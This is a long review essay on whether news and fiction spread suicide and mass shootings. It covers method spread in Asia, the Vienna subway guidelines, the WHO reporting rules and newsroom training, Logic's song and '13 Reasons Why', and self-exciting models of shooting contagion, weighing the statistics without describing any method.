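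Thomas and colleagues also examined two methods that had spread earlier in England and Wales. Male suicide rates rose by 29 percent between 1919 and 1935 and by 23 percent between 1975 and 1992, while rates by other methods fell only slightly. Among women, the overall rate rose by 61 percent in the earlier period but fell by 46 percent in the later one, when few women used the new method. The earlier period shows that a method can spread without television or the internet, though more slowly. Male deaths by the new method increased by about 11 percent a year in that period, compared with 40 percent in Taiwan.

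Chang, Chen and colleagues estimate that by 2011 there had been almost 50,000 more deaths by the Hong Kong method across five Asian countries and territories than if earlier levels had continued. The estimate covers only deaths by this method, so it overstates the number of additional suicides. About two thirds of these excess deaths were in Japan, where suicides by other methods fell among men. From 2008, the Japanese figures also include some deaths by another new method.

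Restricting access to a method tests more directly whether people would switch to another. In a Hong Kong district of about 500,000 people, shops moved the product that the method requires into locked storage, so customers had to ask an assistant for it. Deaths by the method fell, with no clear evidence that people turned to other methods, according to *Assessing the Efficacy of Restricting Access … for Suicide Prevention in Taiwan*. The delay may have been only 10 to 15 minutes. If such a short delay prevented deaths, at least some of the people who used the method would not have died by another. However, the test covered only one district, and it cannot show whether newspapers had created the demand. Chang, Gunnell and colleagues think restricting access may work better than changing media reporting in places where a method is already established.

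### A how-to book and deaths in New York

In 1991 a best-selling American book recommended particular methods of suicide to people with terminal illnesses and gave instructions, which many readers had presumably sought out. *Increase in Suicide by … in New York City* (Marzuk, Tardiff and colleagues, 1993) found that suicides by one of the book's methods rose substantially in the city in the year after publication. Suicides by other methods and the overall suicide rate did not change significantly.

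If a city's total suicides don't clearly rise after a new method is reported, that is weak evidence that readers merely changed methods, because the total varies so much from year to year. In a city that averages 600 suicides a year, the difference between two years has a standard deviation of about 35 from chance alone, so 25 additional deaths would be hard to detect. If the method had been rare, the same 25 deaths would be an obvious increase in suicides by that method.

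A national study in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* (1994) compared suicides in 1991 with those in 1990. Deaths by the rarer of two methods in the book rose from 334 to 437, or 31 percent, far more than chance would usually produce. Deaths by the more common one rose from 3,143 to 3,314, or 5 percent, which is less conclusive. The study found no change in suicides by any of the other methods, but the two increases total only 274 deaths, and a fall of that size spread across all the other methods would be easy to miss. The evidence that the book affected the choice of method is therefore much stronger than the evidence on whether it increased the total number of suicides.

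### Why the 2020 meta-analysis cannot settle the matter

In their analysis of deaths by the reported method, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues excluded studies of emerging methods that had accounted for less than 5 percent of suicides beforehand. This rule excluded 19 papers. Such studies typically follow deaths for longer than the two months the meta-analysis allowed, and their results would be difficult to average with the rest. In Hong Kong, for example, four people died by the new method from 1995 through 1997, and 149 died by it in 1999. The annual rate rose more than a hundredfold, and averaging that with rises of 20 or 30 percent would give a figure that described neither kind of case.

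The pooled 30 percent increase in deaths by a celebrity's method therefore applies only to established methods. The near-zero estimate for general reporting does include the Taiwanese and Hong Kong press studies, but only their data on total suicides. For Taiwan, the meta-analysis lists 5,253 articles, the same number that Chen and colleagues found about other methods, so it appears to omit the articles about the new method.

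One study in the pooled estimate does cover the method that spread from Hong Kong, but at a later stage. When a Taiwanese singer died by this method in 2008, it already accounted for more than a quarter of suicides in Taiwan. Deaths by the method rose by an estimated 9 percent over the next two weeks, the smallest increase in the 11 studies. This would fit Chen and colleagues' view that news has less effect once a method is widely known, but the interval around the estimate runs from a 21 percent fall to a 51 percent rise.

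## The Vienna subway guidelines and their successors

If news stories cause some suicides, more careful reporting should prevent some of them. The best-known test comes from Vienna, where suicides and suicide attempts on the subway rose significantly from 1984 to mid-1987 while newspapers covered them sensationally. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines for journalists, launched a media campaign and asked newspapers to stop reporting suicides or to report them much less.

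Etzersdorfer and Sonneck report in *Preventing Suicide by Influencing Mass-Media Reporting. The Viennese Experience 1980-1996* that coverage then changed markedly and that subway suicides and attempts fell by more than 80 percent between the first and second halves of 1987. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review of prevention measures, gives the counts as 19 and 3. Although these numbers are small, a fall that steep would happen by chance only about once in 2,300 times if the underlying rate had stayed the same. The review also describes a fall of 75 percent that lasted for five years.

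It is harder to dismiss the possibility that subway suicides would have fallen anyway, because the association acted after about three years of rising numbers and counts often fall after a peak. The low counts in later years don't rule this out, since the subway may have returned to its level before 1984. A growing network might also have contributed to the rise, though it cannot explain a sudden fall. *The socio-environmental determinants of railway suicide* describes a study in which subway suicides increased with the number of stations during a period of heavy reporting.

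If individual stories had prompted imitation, suicides should have clustered around them. Sonneck and colleagues compared subway suicides with reports in Austria's two largest newspapers and found no significant link between clusters of suicides and the reports, though a link would have been hard to detect with so few deaths. In an earlier chapter, *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*, Sonneck concluded that any influence of the press was substantial only for special methods of suicide.

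It is also unclear which part of the Vienna guidelines worked. The association asked for less coverage as well as more careful coverage, so the fall in suicides could be due to the near absence of coverage. Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr add in *News for life* that Etzersdorfer and Sonneck judged the improvement in reporting from their own observations, without systematically analyzing the articles.

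A nationwide evaluation in 2007 analysed the articles and found significant changes in both the amount and the quality of coverage. It also compared Austria's annual suicide counts before and after the guidelines and estimated a reduction of 81 suicides a year (95 percent confidence interval 13 to 149). The researchers divided the country into three areas by how widely people read the cooperating newspapers. Most of the reduction came from the area with the highest readership. This pattern is the best evidence that the newspapers contributed, because the effects of another national change around 1987 would not obviously follow their circulation. However, the areas may have differed in other ways.

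An effect of 81 deaths is large for a change in newspaper coverage. Austria had 1,219 unassisted suicides in 2024, according to *Assisted suicide in Austria* (Niederkrotenthaler and Kapitany, 2026), and 81 is about 7 percent of that. The World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023) credits the guidelines with an even larger effect, a 20 percent fall in Vienna's overall suicide rate. That is hard to reconcile with the studies of celebrity suicides. If one celebrity's death raises suicides by 13 percent for a month, it adds only about 1 percent to the year's total. Newspapers could account for a fifth of a city's suicides only if such deaths were very frequent or everyday coverage also did harm, and the 2020 meta-analysis found almost no effect of everyday coverage. Some of Vienna's overall decline probably had other causes.

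### The WHO rules

The Vienna guidelines became a model for other countries, and WHO issued its first guidance for the media in 2000. The fourth and current version dates from September 2023. WHO wrote it with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, and it lists eight things to avoid and six to do. The numbers below are added for reference.

| Rule | Advice to journalists | WHO's reason or further detail |
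|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't make a suicide the top story or repeat it unduly | More suicides follow prominent and repeated stories |
| 2 | Don't describe the method | Vulnerable people may imitate it, and new methods can spread quickly |
| 3 | Don't name or describe the location | A place can gain a reputation that draws others to it |
| 4 | Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide, or present it as a solution | "Increasing suicide rates" is better than "suicide epidemic" |
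| 5 | Don't reduce a suicide to a single cause | Readers with the same problem may identify with the person |
| 6 | Don't use sensational headlines | Leave out the method, the place and usually the word "suicide" |
| 7 | Don't use photographs, footage, recordings or social media links | People may recall the pictures during a later crisis |
| 8 | Don't report the details of a suicide note | They can romanticise the death and encourage identification |
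| 9 | Do say where to find help | List a few services and check their details regularly |
| 10 | Do give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention | Lead with the facts, since audiences tend to remember the myths |
| 11 | Do report how people cope and seek help | Others may adopt the same strategies |
| 12 | Do take particular care with celebrity suicides | Focus on the person's life and the loss to others |
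| 13 | Do take care when interviewing bereaved people or those who have been suicidal | They may be in crisis themselves |
| 14 | Do recognise that the story may affect journalists too | Employers should offer debriefing and support |

The rules let the journalist decide whether to publish, and several allow exceptions. For example, a journalist who decides to mention a method should do so once, in the middle of the story and in the most general terms possible. None of the fourteen rules forbids naming the person who died, although WHO advises great caution with pictures of that person. Rules 13 and 14 mainly protect interviewees and journalists, so studies of contagion have little relevance to those two rules.

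WHO applies the same principles online and also advises news sites to turn off or moderate comments on stories about a suicide. Other organisations have written versions for non-journalists. SAVE, an American suicide prevention charity, advises people in its *Safe Messaging Guidelines* (2026) to begin social media posts about suicide with a content notice so that readers can avoid the subject. The WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Writing about suicide in a responsible way* (2025) is the text of an online course for journalists and students in Estonia.

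### Evidence for individual rules

The guidelines are worded more confidently than the research supports. *Systematic comparison of recommendations for safe messaging about suicide in public communications* (Mishara and Dargis) compared 24 sets of guidelines, 11 guides to terminology and 44 research papers, and found no empirical data that could help support or refute any single recommendation. No recommendation appeared in all 24 guidelines. The organisations agreed more about what to avoid than about what to do, and they disagreed about whether to include personal details of the person who died and whether to use the phrase "suicide attempt", which WHO recommends and some others advise against.

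This finding applies to guidelines for public messages, such as awareness campaigns, and Mishara and Dargis leave open whether rules for news are relevant to such messages. Research on news indirectly supports some of the WHO rules. The studies of celebrity suicides support the advice on celebrities (rule 12) and methods (rule 2), and the Taiwanese newspaper study also supports the advice on methods. The Austrian newspaper data for 2005 provide weaker support for the advice against repetition (rule 1).

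The same Austrian data are slight evidence against the advice to educate the public with facts (rule 10), because articles focused on expert opinion or statistics were associated with more suicides. The WHO itself warns that too many stories about suicide, even educational ones, can harm a community.

The other rules are difficult to test separately because a sensational story usually breaks several of them at once. WHO cites a study of suicide clusters among young people in which Gould and colleagues found that the first death in a cluster was often linked to newspaper stories that were more prominent, explicit and detailed. These stories were more likely, for example, to be on the front page or to have a picture, a headline with the word "suicide", or details of the method or a note. An editor can't tell from this study whether removing only the picture from such a story would help.

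### How far newsrooms comply

The guidelines can prevent deaths only if newsrooms follow them, their coverage then changes, and the change affects readers. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

In 2019, Arendt and colleagues contacted 63 German newsrooms by email, letter and telephone to offer a short online training course, and 41 declined. In South Korea, the government issued guidelines in 2004, but a study of coverage after one celebrity's suicide found that the number of articles about suicide rose about eightyfold in a week. About 37 percent of the articles broke several important WHO rules, such as by describing the method in detail. According to Asian Scientist's *Reporting Celebrity Suicides Could Motivate Copycats*, the researchers wanted the authorities to monitor compliance rather than leave it to journalists.

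Coverage has often improved where organisations have promoted guidelines. The clearest example is Canada, where the national psychiatric association issued guidelines in 2009. Sinyor, Kiss and colleagues coded 988 articles published in 12 Canadian publications between 2002 and 2015 for *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario*. Ten features they considered potentially harmful became less common, including front-page stories, simple explanations and descriptions of methods. Mentions of alternatives to suicide doubled, and messages of hope became four times as common.

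Arendt and colleagues describe less consistent results in other countries. In one European study, front-page stories, sensational headlines and pictures became less common, but there was no clear change in details of the method or place. That last result is disappointing because the rule on methods has some of the best evidence behind it. An Australian study did find fewer details of method or place over six years. In the United States, coverage improved at first, but sensational headlines and speculation about causes later returned to their original level. WHO does not list the UK among the countries where guidelines have improved coverage, although it recommends the experience of the British charity Samaritans as a guide for others.

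Trends in coverage can have many causes, so experiments are useful. In one experiment, journalism students who had seen training material wrote stories that followed the guidelines more closely, especially if the material included a video of an expert. This is good evidence that training can change what someone writes soon afterward, but it doesn't show how an editor will cover a famous person's death months later, under deadline pressure.

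In a larger test in Germany, Arendt and colleagues coded 4,015 newspaper articles about suicide from December 2018 to March 2020, and 51 percent gave the method, the location or both. The daily number of such articles fell by about half after the first period of training and by about half again after the second. But in their model, the number had more than doubled in the months before the first training ended, so the first fall mostly reversed a recent rise. One sensational case during those months produced the highest daily count in the study and may have exaggerated both the rise and the fall.

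More importantly, newsrooms that took the training did not improve significantly more than those that declined it. Arendt and colleagues suggest that the training worked mainly on days of unusually heavy coverage. Newsrooms that accepted the training had four such spikes before it and four after, while those that declined had nine and then 15. The researchers report a significant difference (P = 0.019), but they used McNemar's test, which is meant for paired observations, and these spikes are separate events. Fisher's exact test, a standard choice for such data, gives a P value of about 0.68, so the difference could easily be chance.

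Guidelines also need revision when the subject changes. Assisted suicide has been legal in Austria since January 2022, and *Media portrayals of assisted suicide before, during, and after legalization changes* finds that stigma and romanticising were both common in Austrian newspapers' coverage of it. The newspapers very rarely told readers where to find help in a crisis. Austria, which has the longest experience with such guidelines, thus had no settled rules for a related subject. The study recommends adapting the existing guidelines.

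### Whether better coverage reduces deaths

Sinyor and colleagues found that suicide coverage in Ontario improved in many ways after the 2009 guidelines, but they found no change in the province's suicide counts. They suggest that the guidelines had reached too few journalists, which is possible but hard to reconcile with the improved coverage. The effect may also have been too small to detect. If careful reporting prevented every additional death after one celebrity suicide a year, the annual total would fall by only about 1 percent.

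Arendt and colleagues tentatively estimate that their training for 22 German newsrooms prevented 17 suicides in a year. They compared the five states where participating local newspapers were based with the other eleven and found that suicides rose in the eleven states but not significantly in the five. The size of the estimate is unreliable. Their model implies a gap of 17 suicides for the twelfth month alone, and adding up all twelve months gives about 41. In their simple before-and-after comparison, the gap between the regions grows by 32 suicides a month, or about 385 a year. The training is unlikely to have had an effect that large, so something else was probably changing between the regions. The pandemic also began near the end of the study.

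South Korea passed a suicide prevention law in 2012 and revised its media guidelines in 2013, both intended to prevent imitation after celebrity suicides, according to Jang, Myung and colleagues in *Effect of suicide prevention law and media guidelines on copycat suicide*. Another study examined the deaths of three singers between 2017 and 2019. Over the following ten weeks, suicide rates were 1.21, 1.30 and 1.28 times those in other weeks. These increases were smaller than those in earlier Korean studies, which is consistent with some benefit from the new measures. But the celebrities and their audiences were different, and an increase of 20 to 30 percent is still large.

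Long-term national figures are even harder to interpret. Australia has had national guidelines, known as Mindframe, for 25 years, and a study by the journalism lecturer Jane Stephens found little change in suicide statistics over that time (Medical Xpress, 2024). We cannot tell from this what would have happened without the guidelines. Mestas (2023), in *A Longitudinal Dynamic perspective on quality in journalism*, coded 14,638 articles spanning a century and found that a large amount of low-quality reporting predicted annual increases in suicide rates. This supports the guidelines, although the effect could also run the other way, since a rise in suicides gives newspapers more deaths to report.

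There is reasonably good evidence that guidelines improve coverage, but the evidence that they reduce deaths comes mainly from Austria. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots*, a systematic review, identifies Vienna as the only place where researchers have tested media guidance at a particular site. Given one success in Austria, followed by a null result in Ontario and an ambiguous one in Germany, a modest benefit is plausible but not established.

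### Objections from journalists and others

An editor could reasonably refuse to give up a newsworthy detail for a benefit this uncertain. Some people in suicide prevention also doubt the benefit. Sally Spencer-Thomas' *Is our hyper-focus on “safe messaging” getting in the way* points to the lack of randomised trials showing that safe-messaging guidelines work, and to an experiment whose researchers concluded that some reporting guidelines may be unnecessary. A trial with deaths as its outcome would need enormous numbers of readers, and nobody could ethically assign vulnerable people to read stories that researchers expect to harm them. A better reply is that most of the rules take little away from a story, because readers rarely need to know the exact method or see a photograph of the place to understand what happened. WHO also cites some evidence that people share helpful online stories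 more often than sensational ones, so editors need not assume that careful reporting loses readers.

A rule does more harm when it discourages journalists from explaining a death. *Fidelity assessment of the suicide reporting guidelines in Korean newspapers* lists the nine principles of South Korea's 2013 guidelines, one of which tells journalists not to use a suicide to question social issues. If a worker dies after months of abuse by a manager, that principle could keep the abuse out of the news, and the press freedom objection seems right. The WHO rules are less restrictive. A journalist can follow rule 5 and still report the abuse, as long as the story doesn't present it as the only cause. The American recommendations on the website Reporting on Suicide likewise tell journalists to report the death as a suicide while keeping the location general. WHO acknowledges the public's "right to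 know" and asks journalists to weigh it against the risk of harm.

Silence can also do harm, because it may reinforce the shame that keeps people from asking for help. The American Psychiatric Association's *How to Talk About Suicide on Social Media* quotes psychiatrists who argue that people should keep talking about suicide, but safely. That works only if journalists follow the positive rules as well as the prohibitions. In the German study, only about 3 percent of articles described someone who had overcome a suicidal crisis, and the training did not increase that share. Finding someone who has recovered and is willing to talk takes more work than leaving out a detail, and many newsrooms do not have the time. A newsroom that adopts only the prohibitions may cover suicide less and publish little in place of the lost coverage.

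### Cooperation with editors

Supporters of voluntary guidelines often argue that editors will follow rules they helped to make. In Austria, suicides fell most in regions where cooperating newspapers had the most readers, which fits this view. WHO says that guidelines work only when organisations implement them successfully, and that they must first be adapted to local conditions. Suicides did not fall in Canada, where Sinyor and colleagues suspect that few journalists received the guidelines.

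The Austrian association wrote its guidelines itself and then discussed them with the press, so the Austrian case is evidence for sustained contact with editors more than for joint authorship. Consulting journalists also does not guarantee that newsrooms will take part. Arendt and colleagues showed German journalists an early version of their training video and remade it in response to their suggestions, but nearly two thirds of the newsrooms still declined to take part.

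Some researchers want compulsory rules instead. *The Werther Effect of Two Celebrity Suicides* describes South Korea's press guidelines as unenforceable and calls for regulation of reporting on suicide. Compulsory rules might reach newsrooms that ignore voluntary ones, which probably most need to change. They would also give officials a say in how journalists cover deaths that may embarrass the government, such as suicides in prisons or the army. None of these studies compares voluntary with compulsory rules, so the case for voluntary rules rests partly on press freedom and partly on one promising result from Austria.

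## A song and a television series about suicide

Guidelines recommend that journalists publish stories of recovery and leave out harmful details, but newspapers print so few recovery stories that their effects are hard to measure. Two works released in 2017 reached much larger audiences: a hip hop song in which a suicidal caller gets help from a crisis line, and a television series about a girl who dies by suicide.

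### Logic's song

The American rapper Logic released the song on April 28, 2017, and named it after the phone number of the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, which people now reach at 988. In *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides*, Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021) used Twitter posts to identify when the public was paying attention to the song. They found three main periods, totalling 34 days, and two smaller peaks. They modelled daily calls to the line and daily suicides from 2010 onward to estimate how far both departed from their usual pattern in each period. They adjusted for several celebrity suicides, National Suicide Prevention Week and the television series.

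| Event | Period of attention | Change in calls | Change in suicides (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song released | April 28–30, 2017 | +5.3% | −33 (−77 to +11) |
| Video released | August 17–21, 2017 | +1.7% | +37 (−24 to +98) |
| Performance at the MTV awards | August 28–September 24, 2017 | +8.5% | −150 (−364 to +63) |
| News about the rise in calls | October 10–12, 2017 | +3.6% | +35 (−9 to +80) |
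| Performance at the Grammy awards | January 29–31, 2018 | +6.5% | −30 (−75 to +14) |
| Three main events together | 34 days | +6.9% | −245 (−453 to −36) |

The rise in calls is well supported. The line received an estimated 9,915 extra calls in the 34 days (6,594 to 13,236). The increase was significant in each of the three main periods and largest after the MTV awards, when attention lasted longest. Counting each caller only once gave a similar result.

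The fall in suicides is much less certain. The combined estimate of 245 fewer deaths, or 5.5 percent, was significant, but none of the three periods had a significant fall on its own. The researchers had planned to combine the periods before they ran the analysis, so they did not choose to do so because it gave a significant result. But when they added the two smaller peaks, the fall was no longer significant. The five separate estimates in the table add up to about 141 fewer deaths, or 2.5 percent. The distinction between main and smaller peaks is also slight, since the video drew 1,016 tweets a day over five days and the song's release drew 1,151 a day over three.

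If the crisis line had saved all 245 people, it would have prevented one death for every 40 extra calls. That rate seems high, so either the song also helped people in other ways or the estimate is too large. Three of the researchers had recently worked for the organisation that runs the line, though the study does report the unfavourable check.

The result would be useful even if deaths did not fall. Calls to the line usually surge after a celebrity's suicide, when deaths often rise too. In this case, calls surged after millions of people heard a song about wanting to die, but there was no clear sign of additional deaths.

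### The Netflix series

Netflix released all 13 episodes of *13 Reasons Why* on March 31, 2017. The main character, a 17-year-old girl, leaves recordings that explain her death to the people she blames for it. Suicide prevention groups objected that the series showed her death explicitly and presented seeking help as futile. The show's creators had argued that showing how painful suicide is would deter viewers. Netflix later removed the death scene.

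Two research teams looked for an effect in monthly US death records. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Release of Netflix's 13 Reasons Why and Suicide Rates*, found that the suicide rate among people aged 10 to 17 in April 2017 was 1.29 times what they expected (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.53). They estimated 195 additional deaths by the end of the year. Niederkrotenthaler, Stack and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Increased Youth Suicides in the United States With the Release*, studied people aged 10 to 19 and found 94 additional deaths from April to June, a rise of 13.3 percent (5.5 to 21.1). Neither team found a significant increase among adults over 30.

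The published range for the 195 deaths, 168 to 222, is too narrow. The 195 is the difference between about 1,346 recorded deaths and a forecast of 1,151, but the range is the one a simple count of 195 would give. Chance variation in the recorded deaths alone would widen it to roughly 123 to 267, and error in the forecast would widen it further.

The two studies also disagree about who was affected. Both teams expected a stronger effect on girls, because viewers tend to identify with someone like themselves. Bridge and colleagues found a significant rise only in boys, while Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found one in both sexes, with a larger percentage increase in girls (21.7 percent) than in boys (12.4 percent). Because the two studies use mostly the same deaths, their agreement on an overall increase is weaker evidence than if they had used separate records.

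The methods used don't provide clear evidence of imitation either. Too few teenagers died by the method in the series to allow analysis, and the increase was in deaths by a different, more common method.

### How the choice of trend changes the answer

Youth suicide in the United States had been rising for about a decade before the series appeared, so any estimate of the series' effect depends on how fast the rate would have kept rising without it.

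Suppose an age group averages 100, 100, 104 and 112 suicides a month over four successive years. A television series comes out at the start of the fifth year, and the average rises to 124. A researcher who expects the fifth year to match the fourth finds 12 extra deaths a month. One who fits a straight line to the first four years expects 114 and finds 10. But the yearly increase has been growing by four each year, and a researcher who extends that pattern expects 124 and finds no effect.

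Romer (2020), in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide following release*, argued that this had happened with *13 Reasons Why*. Romer removed a curved trend from the data for boys, along with the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other. The April increase in boys remained, but there was an equally large one in March, when the series was available for only one day. There was no significant increase over the three months after release. Suicides among girls rose slightly in April but not in March. Romer thought this a more plausible sign of contagion, though the rise was not significant.

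Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that they had allowed for trend and season, that Romer had reproduced their April result, and that Netflix had shown trailers throughout March. They added that a boy in the series also attempts suicide, so male viewers had someone to identify with. Romer answered in *Reanalysis of the effects of "13 Reasons Why"* (2020) that their forecast allowed only for straight-line trends, so it would be too low if the rise was accelerating. Romer also cited evidence that the public paid the series little attention before April, including a study that found no noticeable increase in suicide-related Google searches until April 6.

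Romer's argument about March is stronger. A trailer would have to do as much harm as the whole series to explain the March increase, and nothing in the studies of news or fiction suggests that trailers have such an effect. But Romer fitted the curved trend to all 60 months of data, including the nine after the release. If the series caused a lasting increase in suicides, the additional deaths would bend the curve upward, and removing the trend would remove part of the effect.

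Other checks in the original studies do not settle the question. Bridge and colleagues found no change in homicides, which makes a general rise in violent deaths an unlikely explanation. But homicides would also have stayed the same if suicides were accelerating for reasons unrelated to the series. The absence of a clear effect on adults is consistent with the series' young audience, but also with a trend or seasonal pattern specific to young people.

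Romer later obtained weekly counts for 2013 to 2018. According to *Seasonal changes in adolescent suicide explain controversial 13 Reasons Why findings*, a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Romer's own institution, the apparent effect disappeared after adjustment for the usual spring rise and other patterns. Hospital records make a school-year pattern plausible. *Trends and Seasonality of Emergency Department Visits and Hospitalizations for Suicidality* found that visits by young Americans in April were 15 percent above the January rate, while July visits were 37 percent below it. But both original teams had already adjusted for season, so the usual spring rise could explain their results only if their adjustments were too small.

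Results from other countries are mixed. A Canadian study found an increase in suicides among young people in Ontario, while *Demographic Risk Factors for Suicide among Youths in The Netherlands* found no increase among Dutch youth in March and April 2017. The Dutch numbers are so small that a modest increase would be easy to miss. The series may have contributed to some deaths, but the national figures cannot establish that it did.

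### Viewers who stopped watching

A national total could also hide effects that cancel out. Romer and colleagues surveyed Americans aged 18 to 29 before and after the second season. People who started watching and then stopped were especially likely to show an increase in suicide risk, while those who finished the season had less risk afterward and were more willing to help others in distress. Romer and colleagues interpret this as harm to some viewers and benefit to others. But viewers chose whether to continue, and those who stopped may already have been getting worse. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality*, a review of 27 articles about the series, also found reports of both harm and benefit.

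### Fiction in general

Few good studies have tested whether other dramas have the same effect. In *Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide*, Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues (2021) found six studies that compared suicides before and after a fictional portrayal. They rated the risk of bias as moderate in two and serious in four. The two better studies gave a combined rate ratio of 1.18 (1.09 to 1.27).

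Researchers who worked on the meta-analysis also led both of those studies, which are about *13 Reasons Why* in the United States and Ontario. The 18 percent figure is therefore an estimate for one series, and Romer's objection applies to it. For the meta-analysis, the researchers reworked both studies to exclude March 2017 from the periods before and after the release. This keeps a high March figure from distorting the baseline, but it also leaves out the month that is hardest to explain if the series caused the increase.

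Including the four weaker studies leaves the estimate at 1.18 but widens the interval to 1.00–1.40. Only one of the four found an association. It examined a German drama about a student's death that was broadcast in 1981 and again in 1982. The researchers also found signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. For suicide attempts, the two better studies gave a ratio of 1.33 (interval 0.84–2.09), which is compatible with attempts falling or doubling.

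An earlier meta-analysis concluded that fiction has no effect on suicidal behaviour. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues object that it combined laboratory experiments with population studies, and symptoms of depression with deaths. Their criticism is fair, but it only removes one reason to think fiction is harmless and doesn't show that fiction causes harm. The evidence that fictional suicides lead to real ones is much weaker than the evidence that news coverage of celebrity suicides does.

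### Stories of recovery

The 2010 Austrian newspaper study had linked stories of coping to fewer suicides and named this link the Papageno effect. Hawley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Toronto, using 6,367 articles from 2011 to 2014. They classed an article as potentially harmful if it described a celebrity's suicide, or another person's suicide together with the method. A potentially protective article had to include something helpful, such as an alternative to suicide, and mention no death or attempt. Suicides tended to rise after the harmful articles and fall after the protective ones. This supports the Austrian finding, but the benefit could have come from either the helpful content or the absence of a death.

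Randomised trials can separate the two, because researchers decide who sees what. *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents* (Braun, Till and colleagues, 2021), a typical example, assigned 299 adolescents to watch either a video about a boy who overcomes suicidal thoughts by getting help or a video unrelated to mental health. They filled in questionnaires before the video, immediately after it and four weeks later. A meta-analysis of such trials found that stories of hope and recovery reduce suicidal thoughts, according to *Experiences of suicide survivors of sharing their stories about suicidality*. People who were already vulnerable benefited most, and personal stories worked more reliably than other prevention messages.

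These trials are the best evidence that adding something to coverage can help, since random assignment rules out the trends and seasonal changes that complicate the study of *13 Reasons Why*. But they measure suicidal thoughts rather than deaths, which are too rare for trials of this size. Before the series came out, about 0.35 in every 100,000 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide each month, so researchers would have to follow nearly 300,000 of them for a month to expect a single death.

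A story that reduces suicidal thoughts may not reduce suicides. If 4 percent of American adults seriously consider suicide in a year, that is around ten million people, or about 200 for every person who dies by suicide. A story could comfort many of them without reaching the few who would have died. Research on Logic's song is the main attempt to test how a recovery story affects deaths nationwide, and the estimated effect depends on which days the researchers count.

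An editor can still reasonably act on this evidence. The trials support including an account of someone who got through a crisis, and the studies of celebrity deaths support leaving out the method. An editor can make either change without the other, and including the account is unlikely to do harm if it doesn't describe an attempt.

Reaching enough people is harder. The rise in calls was largest when Logic's song had the most sustained attention, but only about 55,000 Twitter users posted about the song in 14 months, compared with about 870,000 who posted about *13 Reasons Why* in three months.

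## Whether mass shootings set off further shootings

Suicide researchers can compare the number of deaths in the weeks after a news story with the number in ordinary weeks. Mass shootings are too rare for this method. The United States has a mass killing, usually defined as an attack that kills at least four people besides the attacker, about once every two weeks. Researchers therefore pool the dates of many attacks and test whether the attacks fall closer together than they would by chance.

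Policy advice already relies on this research. CNA's *Trends and Recommendations Mass Public Shootings* (2026), a brief from an American research organisation, says that mass shootings "may be temporally clustered" and that the risk of copycat attacks is higher after high-profile incidents. The studies behind such statements have reached conflicting conclusions, in one case from the same list of dates.

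### The self-exciting model

Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, made the first estimate. They used a self-exciting model, in which every event raises the chance of another for a while. Seismologists model aftershocks in a similar way. The expected number of events on day t is

N(t) = N₀(t) + n × Σ [e^(−(t − s − 1)/T) − e^(−(t − s)/T)]

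The sum covers every earlier event, and s is the day each one happened. N₀(t) is the background, the number of events expected on day t without contagion, which they took from a running average of the data. The branching ratio n is the number of further events that one event directly sets off, and T is their average delay in days. The bracketed expression is the share of those further events expected on day t. It is largest on the day after an event and then decays exponentially.

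"Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings" fitted a contagion model to USA Today's list of mass killings from 2006 to 2013, and to school shootings and smaller mass shootings recorded by the Brady Campaign, a gun control group.

| Events | Number | Branching ratio (95% confidence interval) | Average delay | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass killings with firearms | 176 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.56) | 13 days | 0.002 |
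| Mass killings without firearms | 56 | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.64) | 12 days | 0.037 |
| School shootings | 188 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.42) | 13 days | under 0.001 |
| Mass shootings with at most three deaths | 373 | 0.28 (0.00 to 0.62) | 38 days | 0.18 |

Towers and colleagues write that each mass killing with firearms incites "at least 0.30" others, but 0.30 is their best estimate, and the interval around it extends below 0.15. On these figures, a mass killing adds about 0.022 to the number expected the next day, compared with a daily average of 0.06. The 13 days are an average delay, so more than a third of the additional killings would come after day 13.

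Each additional killing can set off others in turn, so the total over all generations is 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.027 and so on, or 0.30/(1 − 0.30), which is about 0.43. If 100 killings happened for unrelated reasons, they would lead to about 43 more, or 30 percent of the total of 143. Sherry Towers gave a similar range, 20 to 30 percent, to The Trace, a news outlet that covers gun violence. This calculation widens the uncertainty, since a branching ratio of 0.12 gives a total of 0.14 further killings, while 0.56 gives 1.27.

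Contagion among smaller shootings was not statistically significant, and this result has played a large part in the argument that national coverage spreads contagion. Towers told Smithsonian Magazine, in *Shootings and Mass Murders Seem to Be Contagious*, that such shootings rarely get beyond the local news, so too few potential attackers hear of them. But the estimate for smaller shootings is 0.28, almost the same as for mass killings, and the interval runs from zero to twice the estimate. The data are compatible with no contagion among smaller shootings and with more contagion than among mass killings, so they cannot show that coverage made a difference.

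Towers and colleagues did not measure media coverage, and they say their model tests for contagion "by whatever means". They found that attacks close together in time were no closer geographically than others. National news could explain this, but so could random timing or a nationwide cause. They also acknowledge that lists compiled by private organisations may be biased. For example, a list that depends on news reports might include more incidents in the weeks after a famous attack, when editors are looking for them.

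### Whether the dates look random

Two years later, Lankford and Tomek studied the same 232 mass killings, with and without firearms, and reached the opposite conclusion in *Mass killings in the United States from 2006 to 2013*. They compared the real dates with 500 simulations, each with 232 random dates. They found no evidence of short-term contagion, although they thought that some attackers might imitate others over longer periods. They also found no sign of contagion when they compared killings that had received different amounts of public attention.

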